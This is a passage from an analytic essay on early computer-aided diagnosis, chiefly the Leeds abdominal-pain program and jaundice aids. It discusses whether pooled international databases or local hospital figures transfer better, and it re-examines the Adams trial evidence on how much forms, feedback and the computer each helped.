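Evidence from other programs suggests that local figures help, though sometimes by making a program withhold a diagnosis more often. With figures from Rotterdam, the Warsaw liver network made far fewer wrong diagnoses of Rotterdam patients but reached no conclusion for more than half of them. In 1989 another group revised a Bayesian program for lung disease, replacing experts' estimates with figures from a clinical database. Some of the estimates had been far too high or too low, and the revised program seemed to do better. The group concluded that a program's statistics should come from patients representative of those it will diagnose.

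The main obstacle to a recount is the number of patients it needs. The Leeds ward saw 304 patients in 11 months, and only four had diverticular disease. At that rate, collecting 100 patients with the disease would take about 23 years, and figures based on far fewer would be unreliable.

### Pooling patients from many countries

Pooling solves the shortage of patients. The version of the Leeds program that Adams and colleagues tested in eight British hospitals compared each new patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries, whose records came from the World Organisation of Gastroenterology. According to CORDIS, the European Union's public record of the research it funds, a later, larger European project aimed to collect data on at least 10,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, including at least 100 with each disease that made up more than 0.9% of cases. It eventually covered 15,000 patients,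 through 64 institutions in 19 countries.

The participants also agreed on which items to record, what each term meant and which criteria a final diagnosis had to meet. They put all this into a form and translated it into most major European languages.

Wong and colleagues credit pooling with reducing the differences between sites, but part of that reduction could have come from worse performance at the best hospitals. The worked example shows how this could happen. Rebound tenderness occurs in 60% of appendicitis patients in Leeds and 30% at the hospital where they arrive earlier, so a database with equal numbers from each would give 45%. At both hospitals, it occurs in 10% of patients with non-specific pain.

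| Source of the program's figures | Accuracy in Leeds | Accuracy where patients arrive earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 79% | 68% |
| Both hospitals, pooled | 76% | 76% |
| Each hospital's own patients | 79% | 76% |

Pooling the data removes the 11-point gap between the hospitals, because the second hospital gains eight points and Leeds loses three. Across the two hospitals, the pooled program is better than the Leeds program and slightly worse than two separate programs that each use reliable local figures.

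The pooled program's probabilities are less accurate than this suggests. For a patient with rebound tenderness but a normal appetite, it gives a 49% probability of appendicitis. The correct figure is 56% in Leeds and 39% at the other hospital. Pooling averages patients who come early with patients who come late, so the result is not accurate for either group. It also averages differences in how common a disease is and how freely doctors record a sign. Hospitals that contribute more patients have more influence on the average, so a small hospital with unusual patients may benefit little.

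Pooling can also make the independence assumption less accurate. If doctors at one hospital record every sign more readily than doctors at another, a patient in the pooled data with one recorded sign is more likely to come from the first hospital, and so to have other signs recorded too. The signs then appear together more often than the assumption implies, even if they are independent within each hospital.

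It is unclear how much the pooled data contributed to the smaller differences between European sites, because the project also introduced common definitions and forms. One of the project's goals was to study the database's effect on the program's accuracy, but the size of that effect isn't among the results listed on CORDIS, which concern errors, operations and burst appendixes at participating institutions. The British trial doesn't answer the question either, because Adams and colleagues reported accuracy only for the pooled version.

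The evidence for jaundice is more direct. A diagnostic program called Trialo used figures from Euricterus, a European database that began with 10,004 patients from 28 countries and kept 8,032. *Euricterus* (Reisman, 1998) compared the program's diagnoses with doctors' working diagnoses in three sets of Dutch patients. One set was a random sample from the Dutch part of the project. The other two came from outside it, one from three general hospitals and one from a single hospital's past records. The doctors were right about 80% of the time and the program slightly less often, with no difference between the three sets.

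That is a good result, and it compares the program with doctors on the same patients. Patients with jaundice varied even within the Netherlands, where Reisman found that those in general hospitals were older than those in university hospitals and had different symptoms and diseases. But the three sets contained only 416 patients in total, so a difference of ten points between them could have gone unnoticed. All the patients also came from a country that had contributed to the database, so the result doesn't show how Trialo would have done in one that hadn't.

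A study of neural networks for appendicitis suggests that the choice of test hospital matters too. Researchers trained separate networks on Finnish patients, German patients and both groups together. All the networks classified the Finnish appendicitis cases well, but the one trained only on Finnish patients had difficulty with the German cases. Testing only on Finnish patients might have made the source of the training data seem unimportant.

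### The Copenhagen pocket chart

Researchers in Copenhagen tried to make a diagnostic aid for jaundice so simple that it needed no computer. They recorded 107 items about each of 1,002 consecutive patients. To build a program using Bayes' rule, they dropped 64 of the items after statistical tests, then cut the remaining 43 to 22. This was the Danish program that did about as well on new patients as on those used to build it.

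Their pocket chart, published in 1984, has 21 items on a single card, which *Logistic regression equation* reproduces. Sixteen come from the interview and examination and five from blood tests. Each carries points toward one or more of three decisions:

- whether a blocked bile duct is causing the jaundice
- if the duct isn't blocked, whether the liver disease is acute or chronic
- if it is blocked, whether the cause is benign or malignant

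The doctor adds up the points for each decision, including a constant. A history of gallstones, for example, adds three points for a blocked duct but subtracts seven points for a malignant cause.

Adding points is another way of multiplying odds. In the worked example, the program multiplied the prior odds of 0.57 by likelihood ratios of 6 and 3.5. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If ten points stand for a tenfold change in the odds, the prior odds are worth about −2 points, rebound tenderness 8 and lost appetite 5. The total is 11, and the probability follows from

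odds = 10^(points ÷ 10)

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Eleven points correspond to odds of about 12.6 to 1, or a probability of 93%, close to the 92% the program printed. The difference comes from rounding the points.

The chart's points come from logistic regression, which fits all the weights together, as the Cleveland heart algorithm did. The card doesn't show how much each point is worth, so the example below assumes the same scale, with ten points for a tenfold change.

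For example, a 28-year-old might have known gallstones (3 points), severe pain in the upper abdomen (9), a bilirubin level of at least 200 units (5) and a very high level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile can't drain (11). Adding these points to the constant for a blocked duct, −19, gives a total of 9, which means the odds of a blocked duct are about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

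The chart treats probabilities between 20 and 80%, or totals from −6 to 6 points, as doubtful. If the patient's bilirubin were 190 instead of 210, the total would fall to 4 and the probability to 72%, so the doctor would need more tests before deciding. Sharp cut-offs like these make the chart easy to use but can lead to different answers for nearly identical patients.

Such a chart would probably transfer better than a program with 82 findings and 12 diagnoses. Its questions are broad, and some of its items, such as blood tests, leave doctors less room for interpretation. It also gives no answer in its doubtful zone, where a small change in the odds could reverse the diagnosis. If a hospital knows that blocked ducts are rarer among its patients, it can adjust the constant. Halving the prior odds takes off three points, so the 28-year-old would score 6, on the edge of the doubtful zone.

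But the chart uses some of the findings that caused trouble in transfers. It gives points for weight loss and length of illness, both of which differed between London and Stockholm. Blood tests can also cause problems if laboratories use different methods, because a cut-off that suits one laboratory may not suit another.

Two transfers of the chart followed within four years. In 1987 Lindberg and colleagues applied it to patients in Stockholm, and the title of their paper says the trial "proved" its applicability there. In 1988 Segaar and colleagues applied it in Rotterdam. *Test Selection in Jaundice* (Segaar, Wilson and Habbema, 1992) cites both studies.

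The Stockholm result is encouraging, since the program using London figures had done badly in the same city. However, the chart's task was easier. A fairer comparison for the chart's first decision is the 87% that the London program scored in Stockholm when it only had to tell medical from surgical jaundice. Four of the five people who tested the chart had also helped make it, and developers' tests tend to give better results than outsiders' tests.

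In Rotterdam, Segaar and colleagues later used the chart's method to study how doctors choose tests. They calculated each patient's likely diagnoses and compared the tests these called for with the tests the doctors had ordered. For most tests, the two agreed more often than chance would explain, so the chart's probabilities contained some of the information that guided the doctors. This doesn't show how often the chart's diagnoses were right, because the doctors could have been ordering tests for diseases the patients turned out not to have.

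### One database for everyone, or adjustment at each hospital?

The builders of the pooled databases wanted shared standards of practice as well as a large number of patients. De Dombal (1990), in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, argued that computer support helped mainly by constantly encouraging doctors to do things properly. That required agreement on what good medicine was, and international agreement required countries to work together. On this view, many differences between hospitals are bad habits, and a program that adapted to each hospital would preserve them. If doctors in one city press too lightly to detect rebound tenderness, it would be better to teach them than to re-estimate the program's probabilities from local data.

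Segaar's 1991 thesis, *Decision support for the differential diagnosis of jaundice*, started from the opposite concern, that a program fitted to one hospital's patients may need adjusting elsewhere. Segaar studied this with two series of jaundiced patients from Rotterdam, one of 100 and one of 214. In the propositions printed with the thesis, Segaar also proposed that builders choose the findings a program uses partly by how well they transfer, and that researchers put more effort into evaluating diagnostic aids and less into building them.

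Suppose one finding has a likelihood ratio of 6 at the home hospital and 2 elsewhere, and another has a ratio of 4 everywhere. A builder with only home data would choose the first, while one following Segaar's rule would choose the second. In the Swedish indigestion study, smoking and night pain relieved by food would have qualified under such a rule.

A program limited to the findings that transfer best might do equally well at every hospital but not very well at any, because those findings aren't always the most informative. Choosing them also requires data from at least two hospitals before the program exists. A pooled database could supply this data if it recorded which hospital each patient came from, so the two proposals could be used together.

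The answer depends largely on why hospitals differ. Teaching can help if doctors examine patients or fill in forms differently. Hasman reports that the Leeds program needed a lot of extra work, including training clinicians, before other hospitals could make the best use of it. The case for Segaar's approach is stronger if the patients themselves differ.

The number of patients matters as well. The Leeds ward saw 85 patients with appendicitis in 11 months, so a similar hospital could soon have usable local figures for the common diseases. For rare ones it would have to rely on a pool for many years. It could also combine the two sources:

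combined probability = (W × pooled probability + local patients with the finding) ÷ (W + local patients with the disease)

W is the number of local patients that the pooled figure counts as. Suppose 40% of pancreatitis patients in the pool have a certain sign, and the hospital has recorded it in six of its own eight. If W is 20, the combined probability is (0.4 × 20 + 6) ÷ (20 + 8), or 50%, compared with 75% from the local patients alone. Once the hospital has recorded the sign in 60 of 80 patients, the combined figure is 68%, because the pool has less influence as local data accumulate. Choosing W requires judging how similar hospitals are, and W should be smaller where they differ more.

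A similar debate continues about modern programs. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) take a position close to Segaar's. They argue that demanding programs that work everywhere often leads to mediocre or poor performance at many sites instead of strong performance at one. In their hypothetical example, one hospital's program predicts a contagious bowel infection well but fails at a partner hospital, because only the first has a policy restricting antibiotics. They see no reason for the first hospital to give up a program that works there. In their view, hospitals can instead share the method of building and testing a program, which the second hospital can repeat with its own data.

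They allow exceptions for tasks with strong signals and little local variation, such as reading some medical images. They also think data from several centers may produce programs that transfer better. Their case for local programs is strongest for large hospitals with good records. A small hospital that sees only a few cases of pancreatitis a year doesn't have enough data of its own to repeat the method.

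### Updating programs today

Both approaches now have to allow for change over time. Wong and colleagues call regular updates the typical solution for modern systems, but warn that updates bring risks, including problems with regulatory compliance.

Updating a program with new cases can reinforce its mistakes. If the program misses a case of appendicitis and the hospital never learns that surgeons elsewhere removed the appendix, the next recount will add that patient's findings to the figures for non-specific pain. The program will then be slightly more likely to miss similar cases.

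Recounting the probabilities at each hospital also creates a problem for regulators, who assess a program on evidence about a particular version. Each recount produces another version, which can give the same patient a different diagnosis, so 50 hospitals that each recount would leave 50 programs to assess. Some newer systems could update themselves continuously as data arrive. Futoma and colleagues think this could in theory solve many transfer problems but would pose enormous regulatory challenges. They cite a 2019 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a framework for changes to medical software that uses machine learning.

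Wong and colleagues point to a recent report from an expert group working with Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The report covers how to identify and handle "significant change" caused by data drift.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how significant a change is. At the hospital where patients with appendicitis arrive earlier, a recount would raise the example program's accuracy by eight points. But it would change the first diagnosis for about 38 patients in every 100, correcting 23 diagnoses and introducing 15 errors. A regulator would want to know what happened to those 15 patients, especially if they included people with appendicitis.

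## Did hospitals benefit even where the program was less accurate?

A program that loses accuracy at a new hospital can still help the doctors there. In the eight-hospital British study, the program correctly diagnosed only 68.2% of patients, but doctors' own diagnoses became much more accurate after it was introduced, and fewer patients had a burst appendix or an unnecessary operation. The program came with printed forms and, for some doctors, regular feedback on their own results. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the improvement came from the computer's diagnoses and how much from the forms and feedback.

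### What changed in the eight hospitals

Adams and colleagues compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period, before the hospitals had the computer, with 12,662 from a test period afterwards.

| Measure | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
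| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Management errors that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first doctor was a junior, either a house surgeon or a senior house officer. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that.

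A surgeon who operates sooner, on weaker evidence, will usually reach more appendixes before they burst but also remove more healthy ones. In the study, the rates of burst appendixes and unnecessary operations both fell, which suggests that doctors had become better at telling who needed surgery. Burst appendixes also became rarer as a share of all patients with abdominal pain, from 2.8% to about 1.5%, so the burst rate probably didn't fall only because surgeons were removing more mildly inflamed appendixes and enlarging the total.

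The rise in the first doctors' accuracy is harder to interpret, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as a wrong one. The first doctor wrote no diagnosis for 14% of patients in the baseline period, compared with 2% in the test period. At the three hospitals with the computer in the emergency department, over 60% of patients had "non-specific abdominal pain". If doctors had written that diagnosis for the extra 12%, this alone would have added seven or eight points to their accuracy, out of a total gain of about 20. A form with a space for the diagnosis could have produced that part of the gain without a computer.

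The final diagnosis may also have become easier to match. Staff followed patients only until they left hospital. If a doctor in the emergency department diagnosed non-specific pain and sent the patient home, the final diagnosis might largely repeat the first. At the same three hospitals, the share of patients with non-specific pain who went home without being admitted rose from 59% to 74%. The burst appendix rate is less prone to this problem because a surgeon sees the appendix.

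Other things may have changed between the two periods, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. The mix of hospitals also changed, with the two in Leeds supplying 31% of patients in the baseline period and 44% in the test period. The combined figures would therefore have shifted even if each hospital's results had stayed the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trends were similar at each hospital that had a baseline. But Liu and colleagues thought it inappropriate to combine the results, since the hospitals had followed different protocols and were in effect running eight separate studies.

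### Separating the forms from the computer

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to find out which part of the package was helping. They divided 112 doctors into four groups:

- forms only
- forms and the computer
- forms and feedback on the doctor's own performance
- forms, the computer and feedback

The 1986 paper says that the doctors were "divided" into groups but not that they were assigned at random, so it doesn't support Wong and colleagues' description of the study as one of the first randomized trials of computer support for doctors' decisions. Liu and colleagues class the study as observational. Every group also used the forms, so the forms' effect can be measured only against the baseline period, with all the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison.

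The first doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% in the baseline period to 56.7% with forms, a gain of 11 points, and to 64.8% with forms and the computer, a gain of another eight. In the paper's statistical analysis, the forms and the computer contributed about equally. When feedback was added too, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

Friedman and Wyatt later drew a very different conclusion from the same study. According to Liu and colleagues, they attributed 14 points of the 27-point improvement after six months to the forms, 13 to feedback and only one to the computer's advice.

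The two results may conflict less than they appear to. If a doctor diagnoses appendicitis too often, a series of printouts favoring non-specific pain could correct the habit, and so could a meeting at which the doctor learns how those patients turned out. Whichever comes second will add less. The eight-point difference is between doctors who had the computer and doctors who had only forms. The one-point difference is probably what the computer added for doctors who were already getting feedback. If so, the computer helped, but a hospital could have got nearly the same benefit by telling its doctors what had happened to their patients.

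Doctors could also learn from the computer without using it on their own patients. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared forms alone, forms with immediate computer advice, and forms with a computer teaching package, using 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and Airedale. Computer advice gave better results than forms alone, but the teaching package did at least as well as the advice. Doctors who had used the package got no probabilities for the patient they were examining, so their improvement can't have depended on whether such probabilities were right.

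### Whipps Cross and Airedale

The most detailed figures come from Whipps Cross, one of the eight hospitals. In 1992, Wellwood and colleagues published an analysis of 5,193 patients there, and Liu and colleagues recalculated the results. The last two columns give percentages of all patients in the group.

| Support | Doctors | Patients | Admitted | Appendicitis recognized by first doctor | Burst appendix | Unnecessary operation |
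|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,610 | 42.8% | 29 of 102 (28%) | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 8 | 1,598 | 38.2% | 39 of 92 (42%) | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Forms and computer | 12 | 986 | 38.5% | 35 of 73 (48%) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Forms, computer and monthly feedback | 8 | 999 | 34.2% | 26 of 57 (46%) | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Liu and colleagues call this a randomized trial of 40 doctors, but the counts suggest that at least part of it was not randomized. They report that doctors without support admitted 689 of 1,610 patients. In the 1986 paper, Whipps Cross admitted 689 of 1,611 patients during its baseline period. The other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the 1986 figures for the test period. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the group without support seems to be the patients who came before the computer was installed. A simple misunderstanding would be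 surprising, because Wellwood helped write both the 1986 paper and the 2006 review.

If so, comparing the first row with the other three is another before-and-after comparison. Doctors in the test period may still have been assigned the computer or feedback at random. Among those three groups, adding the computer to the forms made no difference to admissions. Doctors who also had feedback admitted about four percentage points fewer patients, but there were only eight doctors in that group, so one or two cautious or confident ones could account for much of the difference. Burst appendixes and unnecessary operations were too rare at one hospital to show whether the groups differed.

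The computer's advice had little chance to affect diagnoses. Doctors who were supposed to use the computer did so for only half of eligible patients, and they had its answer before making their own diagnosis in only 39%. If the advice had raised accuracy by eight points whenever a doctor saw it in time, the group's accuracy would have risen by only about three points, which could easily go unnoticed among 1,000 patients. The Whipps Cross figures therefore show that making a computer available added little to what the forms achieved, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of the advice itself.

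Wellwood and colleagues traced the gain mainly to doctors recognizing non-specific pain earlier. The admission figures in the 1986 paper fit this explanation. Between the two periods, the admission rate at Whipps Cross fell from 29% to 19% for patients with non-specific pain and rose from 72% to 78% for everyone else. The first doctors to see patients also recognized more cases of appendicitis, but only 6% of patients had it, so that improvement added one percentage point to overall accuracy.

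Hospitals could keep the package going long after a trial. Airedale used the program for 12 years, on 5,512 cases, so early enthusiasm is an unlikely explanation for its interest. We can't tell from this record what the computer contributed, because the hospital kept the forms and the habit of checking results for as long as it kept the program.

Some evidence from long-term use suggests that the computer itself helped. At hospitals where it was unavailable for a time, unnecessary operations and burst appendixes became more common again, even though staff were still filling in the forms. This counts against the idea that the forms produced all of the benefit. However, a hospital that stops running the program may also stop reviewing its doctors' results, and the loss of that feedback could also explain the increase.

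### Sutton's objection

In the 1989 review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the program, but thought the program itself was unlikely to be the reason. It was less accurate than clinicians, as it was in *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* Sutton attributed much of the benefit to structured forms and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on these instead of the computer.

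In the 1986 figures, the program was less accurate than some clinicians but more accurate than others. Its 68.2% was below the 74.2% that surgical teams reached after tests in the test period, but far above the 45.6% that junior doctors reached on their own. It was also above the 56.7% they reached with forms, although these figures cover somewhat different patients. A program that can't teach a consultant anything may therefore still help the house surgeon who sees the patient first. Doctors with forms and the computer also did better than doctors with forms alone, so the forms don't account for all of the improvement.

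This reply doesn't show that the computer was the best use of a hospital's money. If Friedman and Wyatt were right, feedback would have produced most of the same gain even without the computer. Adams and colleagues themselves called the computer "merely a part" of a package that encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. They and Sutton largely agreed about the forms but differed on whether the computer was worth having as well. The division of doctors into groups was not rigorous enough to settle that question.

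### The 2006 review

Liu and colleagues treated accuracy and benefit as separate questions in their review of research on diagnostic aids for abdominal pain. They wrote the review for Britain's Health Technology Assessment program, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and tools are worth using.

Liu and colleagues found 13 studies that compared the accuracy of an aid with that of unaided doctors in diagnosing appendicitis. The aids raised about 38% fewer false alarms than the doctors. They may have missed about a third more cases, though that difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues concluded that such aids could help confirm appendicitis but not rule it out.

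They examined 15 studies of benefit and accepted only the one from Whipps Cross. They rejected 13 of the others because the aid wasn't assigned at random, and described good evidence in this area as virtually non-existent. If the group without support at Whipps Cross was the baseline period, even that study doesn't provide a randomized comparison between having an aid and having none.

According to the review, a paper checklist is probably 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer. That figure seems to come from dividing the price of a handheld computer, £70 to £450, by the price of a sheet of paper, at most 50 pence, on the assumption that both help patients equally. But a hospital needs a new sheet for every patient and can reuse the computer. A £450 computer used for 900 patients costs 50 pence per patient. Paper is still cheaper, because the Leeds program needed the form as well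 and someone had to enter the findings and maintain the machine, but the difference is far less than 900-fold.

Staff time was probably the larger burden, and a hospital couldn't benefit from the program if its doctors had no time to use it. At Whipps Cross, doctors spent about three minutes on the form and five on the computer. At another of the eight hospitals, they used the computer for 64% of patients early on and for only 10% later. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) investigated why a trial in the northwest of England had run into difficulties. Seven health districts there introduced the program in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely a year later.

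### Why doctors can improve when the program is wrong

The original Leeds trial is an early example of doctors improving without the program's advice. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial. Yet for at least the first 304 patients, the team hid the program's answers from the doctors in charge. Those doctors knew their diagnoses were being compared with a computer's, and their registrars recorded every patient's findings in the same careful way. After the trial closed in August 1972, the rate gradually rose back toward its old level.

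Very little of the package depends on the figures in the database. The form prompts doctors to ask where the pain started, regardless of which city the program's probabilities came from. Monthly meetings about missed cases use the hospital's own final diagnoses. Only the printout can become less accurate when the program moves to a new hospital, and even an inaccurate printout may help if it makes a doctor reconsider the case.

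Suppose a doctor is right for 65 of 100 patients and a transferred program is right for 55. Both are right for 40, only the doctor for 25, only the program for 15, and neither for 20. A doctor who ignores the program stays at 65, and one who always follows it drops to 55. But a doctor who re-examines the 40 patients for whom only the doctor or only the program is right might settle on the correct diagnosis for 32 of them, and would then be right for 72 patients, more than either alone.

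The gain comes from the second examination, so it depends on the doctor not trusting the program too much. Liu and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of 1,484 patients in which doctors may have done so. With an aid, doctors recognized 95.5% of appendicitis cases instead of 91.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also wrongly suspected appendicitis in 22% of the other patients, up from 14%, a rise too large to attribute to chance. A program with the wrong probabilities for its new hospital could cause this kind of harm even if the forms helped doctors, and a single figure for the doctors' accuracy would show only the net result.

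An improvement in doctors' accuracy is therefore no evidence that a program has transferred successfully. A hospital that used the forms but never ran the program might still have seen its junior doctors' accuracy rise from 46% to 57%. Nobody could have told from that rise if the program's probabilities were wrong for the hospital's patients.

Comparing the program's answers with the final diagnoses would show whether it was accurate at the new hospital, but not whether it helped. To measure its benefit, the hospital would need to randomly assign some doctors to use only the forms and others to use the forms with the computer.
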